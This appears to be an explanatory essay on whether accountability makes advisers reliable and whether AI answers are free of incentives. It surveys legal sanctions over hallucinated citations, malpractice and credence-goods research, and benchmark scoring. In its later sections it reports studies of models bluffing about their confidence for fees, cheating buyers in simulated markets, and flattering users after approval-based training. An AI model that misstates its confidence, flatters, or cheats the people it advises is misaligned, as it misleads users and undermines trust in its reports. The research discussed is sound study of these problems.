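Percy and d'Avila Garcez count insurers among the parties that could hold AI companies to account. Insurance or a warranty would replace an uncertain lawsuit with an agreed payment, and its price would give users information about a chatbot's accuracy. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and each error costs $2,000, full cover must cost at least $100 per answer. At 99.5% accuracy, it could cost little more than $10. A user who knew nothing about tax could learn something about two tax chatbots by comparing their premiums.

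A seller's warranty would also be more credible than its advertising. BeSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a review by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, of how legal tech vendors have described their products. He found that most overclaimed about hallucinations and later retreated from those claims, at least implicitly. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that legal research tools with built-in search hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A company that had promised to pay for each error would have had a strong reason to measure its hallucination rate before advertising.

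If an insurer repays every loss, the designer has no financial reason to make a check that costs $60 and prevents $80 of losses on average. The usual remedy is a deductible, which leaves her to pay the first part of any loss. Her check catches 80% of errors that occur 5% of the time, so a deductible of D makes it worth 0.04 × D to her. The deductible would have to be at least $1,500 to justify a $60 check, leaving only $500 insured. If a check cost $5, a deductible of $125 would be enough. Insurance therefore works best where checking is cheap, or where the insurer can require a check and confirm that it took place.

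Failures are harder to insure when many products depend on one model. Take 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $1 million and will seldom pay more than $1.2 million. If a single flaw in a shared model would trigger all the claims, the expected payout is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. It would have to hold far more capital and charge for it, or exclude such failures from the policies.

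### Professionals who sign the work

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for it, no matter which company built the AI model that helped write it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten of the made-up cases. The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

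In Charlotin's entries for late April and early May 2026, people representing themselves mostly received warnings, while the lawyers who had to pay owed between $1,000 and $17,200. In three entries, Charlotin names a specialist legal product, CoCounsel or one from LexisNexis, as the tool used. The lawyers in those cases paid between $1,001 and $2,500, and the entries list no penalty against a vendor.

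Sanctions of this kind punish the lawyer but do little for the client, who may even suffer if the court strikes the brief. The money can go to the other side. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations. A client who wants compensation usually has to bring a separate malpractice claim.

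Courts also consider whether the person who answers for a filing had a real chance to check it. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

### Why fabricated citations persist

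Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity around *Mata* to stop lawyers from making the same mistake, but they kept making it. The number of cases depends on how many filings use AI, how often the AI invents something, how often nobody checks, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Only the third factor directly measures whether accountable people are taking care.

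AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. If AI-assisted filings grew by a fifth between the first and third quarters, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third.

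Some of this decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. About a quarter of the older cases therefore seem to have been added to the database after that date, and the same could happen with recent cases.

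Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which would lower the second factor even if no one had become more careful. But models did not improve steadily. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1, now an old model, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations would have a 64% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

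The database can't show how many lawyers the sanctions have deterred, because it doesn't include briefs corrected before filing. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The cases do show that a licence, a signature and the risk of public embarrassment don't reliably make people check.

One reason may be that the penalties are too small. Suppose one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, courts notice half of these, and the fine is $2,500. Skipping the check then costs a lawyer $125 on average, which is less than two hours of her time is worth. If damage to her reputation brings the total penalty to $20,000, the average cost is $1,000 and she should check. But if she believes that only one brief in 1,000 contains an invented case, she will put the average cost at $10. Even a tenfold increase in the penalty would raise that only to $100, so threats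 have little effect on people who don't expect to be wrong.

Ignorance doesn't explain every case. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after he had been alerted to the problem. The court fined him $5,000 for them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Time pressure probably plays a part too. Checking can use up the hours that AI saved, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

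Courts are unusually well suited to holding users accountable. The signer's name is on the document, the opponent has a paid lawyer looking for mistakes, and anyone can look up a citation for free. Other errors are harder to catch. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Such a brief cites real cases, so a citation search would not reveal these errors, and a client who lost because of them might never find out why.

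## Whether accountability makes human advisers reliable

Those who think advice needs an adviser with something at stake assume that people give better advice when they can suffer for bad advice. Medicine allows a better test of this than the court cases over invented citations, because American states have made doctors easier or harder to sue at different times, and hospital records show what happened to the patients.

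### Malpractice law and the quality of care

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, searched for studies published between January 1990 and November 2019 that compared doctors' risk of being sued with the quality of care. They found 37. The studies measured the risk in many ways, including insurance premiums, the number and size of payments to patients, and state laws restricting claims. Because the studies differed so much, Mello and colleagues didn't combine them into a single estimate. They counted how many found a connection instead:

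| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some evidence of one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The evidence in the last column is mostly weak, and in some studies the association appeared only in certain analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Their review provides little evidence about pharmacists or family doctors, since 28 of the 37 studies covered only hospitals.

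In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, the editorial published alongside the review, Sage and Underhill call the review's conclusion convincing but explain how it could have missed a real effect. Some of the studies examined subtle changes in state law, and doctors often don't know their state's law. A change that doctors don't know about can't make them more careful, so pooling these studies with the others may have biased the result towards finding no effect.

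Reverse causation is a more serious problem. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of risk included the number of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance, and careless doctors attract more claims. If the threat of claims also makes doctors more careful, the two effects offset each other, and a study could find no association even though the threat works. Studies of changes in the law are less vulnerable to this problem.

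Sage and Underhill also doubt that lawsuits reliably pick out bad care. Many patients injured by negligence never sue, and some who do sue have no case. The threat of a lawsuit should deter carelessness only to the extent that care lowers a doctor's chance of being sued. Suppose a lawsuit costs her $50,000 in lost time and reputation, and follows 3% of careless treatments and 1% of careful ones. Being careful then saves her an average of $1,000 per treatment (2% of $50,000). If she believes that lawsuits are random, she will think it saves her nothing. Insurance weakens the threat further by paying most of the damages.

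### What the law asks of doctors

The threat of a malpractice suit can improve care only if the law requires better care than doctors already give. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, point out that American courts have generally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. If every doctor in an area skips a useful test, a doctor who skips it has met the standard. Larger damages give her little reason to order the test, except for the worry that a court might misjudge what is customary.

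Frakes and Jena therefore studied two kinds of legal change. One was a cap on damages for pain and suffering, which makes losing a case cheaper but doesn't change the standard of care. The caps made no significant difference to avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening, injuries to mothers in childbirth, or hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. Even at one end of the 95% confidence interval, having no cap was associated with only 2% fewer deaths.

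The other change replaced local custom with a national standard. This raised the standard where local doctors had been doing less than the national norm and relaxed it where they had been doing more. Quality rose substantially where the standard was raised but didn't fall where it was relaxed. The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), describes the rise more cautiously, as evidence that quality "may improve".

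This is the best evidence here that the law can make doctors more reliable, but fear may not be the whole explanation. Doctors also learn from a national standard what good care looks like. A doctor who adopts a better practice because of what they learned has no reason to drop it when the law is relaxed, which would explain why quality didn't fall.

In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 findings on laws that restrict lawsuits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally don't harm patients. A hospital association funded the review. The review includes some contrary results. One study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after states introduced caps, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a finding of no effect sometimes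 means only that the estimate was too imprecise to detect one.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares patients who could sue with patients who couldn't. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. The study also used closures of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to the patients. So the threat of lawsuits does seem to lead some doctors to practise defensive medicine, ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves.

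### Selling what buyers can't judge

Besides suing, customers can hold an expert to account by taking their business elsewhere, but this works badly for credence goods, where the buyer doesn't know what she needs. A mechanic can replace parts that were fine (overtreatment), do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), or charge for work he never did (overcharging).

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 936 students in a market of this kind. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only a minor problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed either. Only the seller knew which treatment the buyer needed. A buyer whose problem was fixed got 10 points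 minus the price, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

If sellers care only about money, this market should collapse. Every seller will provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average to the buyer. She can get 1.6 points by staying out, and prices are whole numbers, so she will pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns only 1 point and would rather stay out too.

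Dulleck and colleagues then tested four remedies, separately and in every combination. Liability meant the seller had to provide a treatment that worked. Verifiability meant she could charge only for the treatment she provided. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let buyers choose among the four sellers. The table gives the main results. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a serious problem who paid for treatment and got the cheap one, and the last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

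| Remedy | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

The experiment imposed liability through software that prevented sellers from undertreating anyone, not through the threat of a penalty. The result therefore supports the stake view less than it seems to. It also doesn't conflict with the malpractice studies, because a doctor can undertreat a patient and hope that nobody sues. The result shows how much buyers would gain from a guarantee that always worked. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is hard to create in practice, since a court often can't tell whether a treatment succeeded.

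Reputation led more buyers to trade but didn't make sellers treat them better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may even have made buyers too trusting. But reputation had little chance to work in this experiment, because buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment wasn't found out when the problem was minor. In similar experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues, buyers always discovered bad quality, and reputation had a large effect, as the reputation condition predicts. Combining several weak remedies also helped somewhat. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, undertreatment fell to 36% when verifiability, reputation and competition were all in place.

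Real experts have more to lose than students do, but they also give bad advice when patients can't detect it. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists, carrying the same X-ray each time. He had slight decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such decay, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed one to six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

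Each extra day's wait for a dentist's next appointment was associated with a fall of more than one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary filling. Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes, but those shouldn't depend on how busy a dentist is, so dentists with time to spare seem to have been readier to find work. In some visits the patient mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis. This made him more likely to find out about bad advice, but it had no significant effect overall. The study couldn't measure undertreatment, because leaving a patient without treatment he needed would have been unethical.

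Reputation probably restrains some sellers outside the laboratory. Rasch and Waibel studied car repairs and concluded that garages have more incentive to overcharge if they care little about their reputation or are in financial trouble.

### How being answerable affects judgement

Economists mostly ask whether an adviser will be honest, while psychologists have asked whether people think better when they know they will have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement.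 Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

An earlier experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, helps to explain why. People who knew what their audience thought tended to shift their views towards it, while those who didn't know considered more sides of the question. People who had already committed themselves to a position concentrated on defending it. A pharmacist could respond in any of these ways. If a customer says that her doctor has always let her take this painkiller, the easiest reply is to agree. If the pharmacist approved the same combination last month, she has a reason to look for evidence that it was safe.

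Professionals show a similar tendency. *Do the Right Thing* describes a study in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers compare judging intelligence analysts by their results with judging them by how they reason. Judging by results can punish good analysts for bad luck, and people learn to cheat. The food company H. J. Heinz paid bonuses to managers whose division's earnings had grown since the previous year. Managers responded by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which cost the company money. But judging people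 by their reasoning can become a ritual in which they work hard to look rigorous. Malpractice law has some of the disadvantages of both. The legal test is whether the doctor followed proper practice, but a case usually begins only after a bad result, when the doctor already has a decision to defend.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without improving their ability to tell true cases from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers describe three equally skilled forecasters who must decide which countries are building nuclear weapons. One who fears missing a real programme will raise many false alarms, and pressure will not help with a country whose behaviour is consistent with either having a programme or not having one.

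The same could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose a pharmacist judges 1,000 combinations of medicines, 900 safe and 100 dangerous. She approves 855 of the safe ones and 20 of the dangerous ones, so 97.7% of her approvals are right. Then a colleague is sued, and she becomes more cautious. She now approves only 600 of the safe combinations and two of the dangerous ones. Now 99.7% of her approvals are right, although she knows no more pharmacology than before and her overall accuracy has fallen from 93.5% to 69.8%. The woman with the headache can put more confidence in this pharmacist's approval, which is a real benefit of accountability. But more customers go without a painkiller they could safely have taken, and they will probably never find out.

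### Experts whose accuracy nobody scored

Some experts have excellent reputations even though nobody has checked whether they are right. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. They made more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades. On average, they did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than the others.

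These experts had reputations to lose, but being wrong rarely damaged those reputations. Hardly anyone kept a record of their forecasts, and many were too vague to score. When a forecast failed, the expert could still say it was basically right and only the timing was off. In terms of the reputation condition, their chance of exposure was close to zero, so their reputations depended on other things, such as being interesting.

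Tetlock's study shows that an expert's standing is poor evidence of accuracy in a field where nobody counts the errors. It doesn't show that scoring the experts would have made them accurate, because world politics is hard to predict and Tetlock did not compare them with similar experts whose results were public.

### Less accountability and none at all

Most of the evidence from medicine concerns small changes in accountability. A cap on damages makes a lawsuit less costly, but the doctor still has a licence, years of training, and colleagues who may notice her mistakes. Sage and Underhill note that hardly any studies have a comparison group with no liability. They add that doctors have other reasons to do good work, such as concern for their patients and pride in their skill.

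The stake view predicts that a small change in what an adviser stands to lose will often make no difference. In the earlier example, an adviser who was certain to be found out would gain 500 by cheating and lose 900. She would still be honest if a new law reduced her loss to 800, although she would cheat if she had nothing to lose. A study of the new law would find no effect, but this would not show that accountability had never mattered.

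Even the doctors in the military hospitals were free from only one kind of accountability, since they still needed qualifications and answered to superiors. Sellers in the laboratory market without remedies had even less accountability, yet 27% of them provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But the software told sellers what each buyer needed, so the experiment couldn't show whether accountability makes people more competent. A study of practising doctors also can't show who would offer medical advice if nobody needed a licence.

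In a study in India that Gottschalk and colleagues describe, Das and colleagues (2016) sent people trained to describe the symptoms of particular diseases to public and private health providers. The private providers lacked medical qualifications, but they diagnosed and treated the patients about as well as the public ones did, because they made more effort. Doctors who worked in both settings also gave better care in their private clinics, where their income presumably depended more on keeping patients. But about 70% of all the providers gave treatment that the patient didn't need.

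## Whether AI answers come without incentives

Whether AI answers come without incentives depends on what counts as an incentive. A Swiss dentist with a free afternoon can earn about 500 francs by recommending unnecessary fillings, whereas a language model has no appointments to fill and collects no fee. Its answers might therefore seem free of the motives that distort human advice.

People use "incentives" to mean training rewards, assigned goals or commercial interests. Training rewards are scores that developers use to adjust a model's weights before users ask it anything. No training reward depends on the answer a user then gets, but that answer still reflects what was rewarded in training. Assigned goals are instructions in a prompt, such as to sell a product, and apply only while they remain in it. Commercial interests belong to the company behind the model, which chooses the training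 rewards and often writes part of the prompt. A model's answers can therefore serve someone else's interests even if the model has none of its own.

### Why guessing pays

Some false answers would occur whatever developers rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to the initial training on text. They compare generating valid statements with the apparently easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that, apart from corrections that are usually small,

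error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting,

where the sorting test contains equal numbers of valid and invalid statements. A model that can't tell a stranger's real birthday from an invented one will sort about half of them wrongly, so nearly every such birthday it generates will be wrong. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities cause little trouble because the text mentions them so often.

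A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores none, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when p is small, as it is for a stranger's birthday.

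Kalai and colleagues propose that the test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns more than declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and is worth giving. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model does better to decline.

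The same threshold applies when a user decides whether to act on an answer that would bring a benefit of 1 if right and a loss of 3 if wrong. A test with the same stakes as the painkiller question would deduct 500 points for a mistaken yes.

Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The results come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last two columns of the table apply penalties to them.

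| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models would score higher under either penalty if they declined every question.

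Penalties work only on errors that the grader catches. Suppose a grader misses half of all wrong answers and marks them as right. With a penalty of 3, a wrong answer then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. Guessing has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of the 75% required if the grader caught every error. The chance of exposure matters for training rewards much as it does for a pharmacist's reputation. That chance could fall well below one half on questions that the graders can't answer themselves.

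### Attempts to change the scoring

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four others, including the mathematics test GSM8K. Developers compare versions of a model on such benchmarks and keep those that score well, so the scoring can favour versions that guess even if nobody uses it directly as a training reward.

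Some testers have changed their scoring. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In the current version, a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones has a net score of zero, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the company's overall ranking still gives more weight to accuracy on this test (10%) than to avoiding hallucinations (5%), according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*.

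Researchers have used stricter thresholds. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, and so a threshold of 80%, to commercial products that look up answers in a collection of documents. The researchers didn't mention the penalty in their questions, so they measured how the products behave as sold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule to train a model and to score it. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. Leading developers publish little about their own training rewards, so outsiders can't easily tell how far they have adopted similar rules.

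Scoring that penalizes errors could change which methods developers adopt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers and declined if they disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut right answers from 49 to 42 per hundred and wrong answers from about 44 to 14. A developer judged on accuracy would reject the safeguard, while one who lost a point for each error would adopt it.

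Telling a model about the penalty helps less than one might hope. The four models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored worse than if they had declined everything. Smaller models hardly responded to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased.

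Training hasn't clearly made models follow stated confidence thresholds. Moon trained one model to do so and found that it didn't apply new thresholds consistently. In earlier work that Moon cites, reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers) also left decisions insensitive to the threshold, and models trained for a single penalty did better. So if a user tells a small open model to answer only if it is 99% sure, its answers may not meet that standard.

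### Rewarding approval

Developers also train models on what people like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version.

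Suppose, for example, that 70 of every 100 users are right about the topic they raise and 30 are wrong. Users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 40% of answers that correct them. A model that is always right gets approval 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of the time. A model that always agrees gets approval 80% of the time, although it is right only 70% of the time.

A reward for accuracy can outweigh this effect if it has enough weight. In the example, let approval make up a share w of the total reward and accuracy the rest. The truthful model earns 0.68w + (1 − w) and the agreeable one earns 0.8w + 0.7(1 − w), so the agreeable model earns more once w exceeds about 71%. Someone could raise w above that level without wanting flattery, perhaps because it is easier to find out whether people approve of an answer than whether it is accurate.

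The problem extends beyond one update. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that document models giving agreeable answers, and models losing accuracy after developers aligned them to be friendly. The woman with the headache would be most at risk if she asked, "It's fine to take these together, isn't it?"

### The Confidence Game

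An AI answer can sound surer than it should because of an incentive to win approval or to earn a fee that depends on being chosen. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent earns money each time a user relies on it.

A user and an agent interact for two rounds. In each round the user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance), then reports high or low confidence. The user gains 0.50 by doing the task herself and, on average, the chance of success minus 0.10 by delegating, so she should delegate when that chance is above 60%.

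The agent collects its fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever earns it the most. She also doesn't know whether it has high ability and finds 80% of tasks easy, or low ability and finds only 20% easy. She sees how the agent performs only when she delegates.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence whenever that would win the fee. In the first round, if an agent reports high confidence and then fails, a user who expects every report to be honest concludes that it had an easy task and was unlucky, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore bluff, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

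If the user expects some bluffing, failure becomes costly. Let the agent give weight δ to the present fee and 1 − δ to the next one, and suppose a single failure would end her trust. Bluffing on a hard task gains 0.10 × δ, but 85% of the time it loses a future fee worth 0.10 × (1 − δ). Always bluffing pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. This is the reputation condition again, with an 85% chance of exposure. An agent that cares more about the future bluffs less often, but it still bluffs sometimes, because if it never did, failure would look like bad luck again.

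Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't misreport through ignorance. They assigned it the goal of maximising its total weighted payoff over the two rounds. It received 0.10 for each round in which the user delegated and nothing otherwise. They also told it in the prompt that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true probability of success.

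The researchers collected 3,999 valid reports across 100 combinations of δ and the user's beliefs about the agent. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, even though it had information that it would probably fail the hard ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicted. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on only 72% of them, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

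The result shows that a few sentences in a prompt can lead a model to report the wrong confidence even when it can work out the right one. It doesn't show that chatbots inflate their confidence without such a goal. The prompt offered a fee only for delegation, though no real money was paid and the model had no use for any. The prompt also gave the model permission to mislead, and the researchers didn't test the fee and the "strategic" label separately.

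In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions without being told its chances. When it gave an answer with at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it.

Bluffing also makes a report of high confidence less useful to a user who allows for it. If she knows that the agent has high ability and bluffs at the measured rate, a high report implies about a 76% chance of success, down from 85% for an honest agent, and she should still delegate. If a low-ability agent bluffed at the same rate, a high report would imply only about a 36% chance, and she should do the task herself. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the benefit she would have got from an honest agent. Most of that loss remains even if she understands exactly how the agent reports, because the reports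 no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

### Language models as sellers

Two studies have put language models in the same credence-goods market as the students. In this market, only the sellers know whether a buyer needs the cheap treatment or the expensive one.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran single-round markets with different combinations of people and models. When models played both sides and sellers had no liability, no trades took place. The sellers set high prices and consistently chose to cheat, and the buyers stayed away. Markets with only people worked better, partly because some human sellers were honest without being forced to be. When no liability rule protected buyers, human buyers were less willing to approach AI sellers than human ones. AI sellers still got more of the gains than human sellers did, at the buyers' expense.

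Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 for every buyer and seller. Some markets lasted one round and others lasted 16. The sellers' prompts had one of four objectives: maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, maximise the two sides' joint payoff, or no stated objective. In half of the longer markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so a seller could build a reputation with each buyer. The table shows results without liability or any other rule on treatment and pricing. The highest possible total income over 16 rounds was $384 in simulated money.

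| Sellers' objective | Choices in a one-round market | Total income with reputation | Total income without reputation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Own payoff | Always the cheap treatment at the high price | $155 | $244 |
| None stated | Always the cheap treatment at the high price | $322 | $234 |
| Fairness | Mostly honest, with some unnecessary treatment | $340–350 | $340–350 |
| Joint payoff | Almost always honest | $340–350 | $340–350 |

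Whether sellers cheated constantly or almost never depended on their objective. Reputation had no consistent effect. When buyers could recognise sellers, those with no stated objective cheated slightly less and buyers earned more. But when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, buyers earned $55 over the 16 rounds with reputation and $160 without it, compared with about $102 if they had stayed out of the market. Reputation can't deter cheating if buyers keep returning to whoever offers a low price, as these buyers did.

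Liability worked better. Every buyer took part when Erlei and Meub imposed the same unbreakable rule as in the student experiment. But sellers that weren't told to consider the buyer still gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one.

The version with no stated objective is not a fully neutral test of how a model behaves when left alone. Its prompt instructed the model to act as a participant in the experiment and find a strategy, and it called the two sides Player A and Player B instead of, say, dentist and patient. A model may treat this as a game to win and still answer a real question about fillings honestly. Honest objectives also lost money for sellers. Those told to maximise the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost $60 on average over the 16 rounds, which no real business could keep up.

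### No fee to protect, but an owner

The absence of personal motives is still an advantage. A chatbot shown the Swiss patient's X-ray could make a mistake, but it would have no empty appointments giving it a reason to recommend more fillings. It also has no earlier diagnosis to defend in front of colleagues and wouldn't order extra tests out of fear of a lawsuit. If its training rewarded accuracy and its prompt contained no sales target, it might give more impartial advice than many people whose income depends on what they recommend.

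An AI model's answers can reflect its owner's incentives. *Can You Trust AI?*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, describes asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, whether Amazon is a monopoly. Alexa said it didn't know, although it readily criticised other technology companies. The essay then imagines a chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker. The essay predicts that hallucinations will become much rarer, but its objection would apply even to a model that never stated a falsehood. Everything the chatbot said about the hotel could be true even if a different hotel would have been better for the user.

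A commercial interest can also favour accuracy. A company that sells a coding assistant will lose customers if the code doesn't run, because programmers find out within minutes. A company that answers questions about painkillers faces much less of this pressure, because its users are less likely to discover errors quickly. But they do notice whether an answer was pleasant, which gives the company a reason to reward answers that please them.

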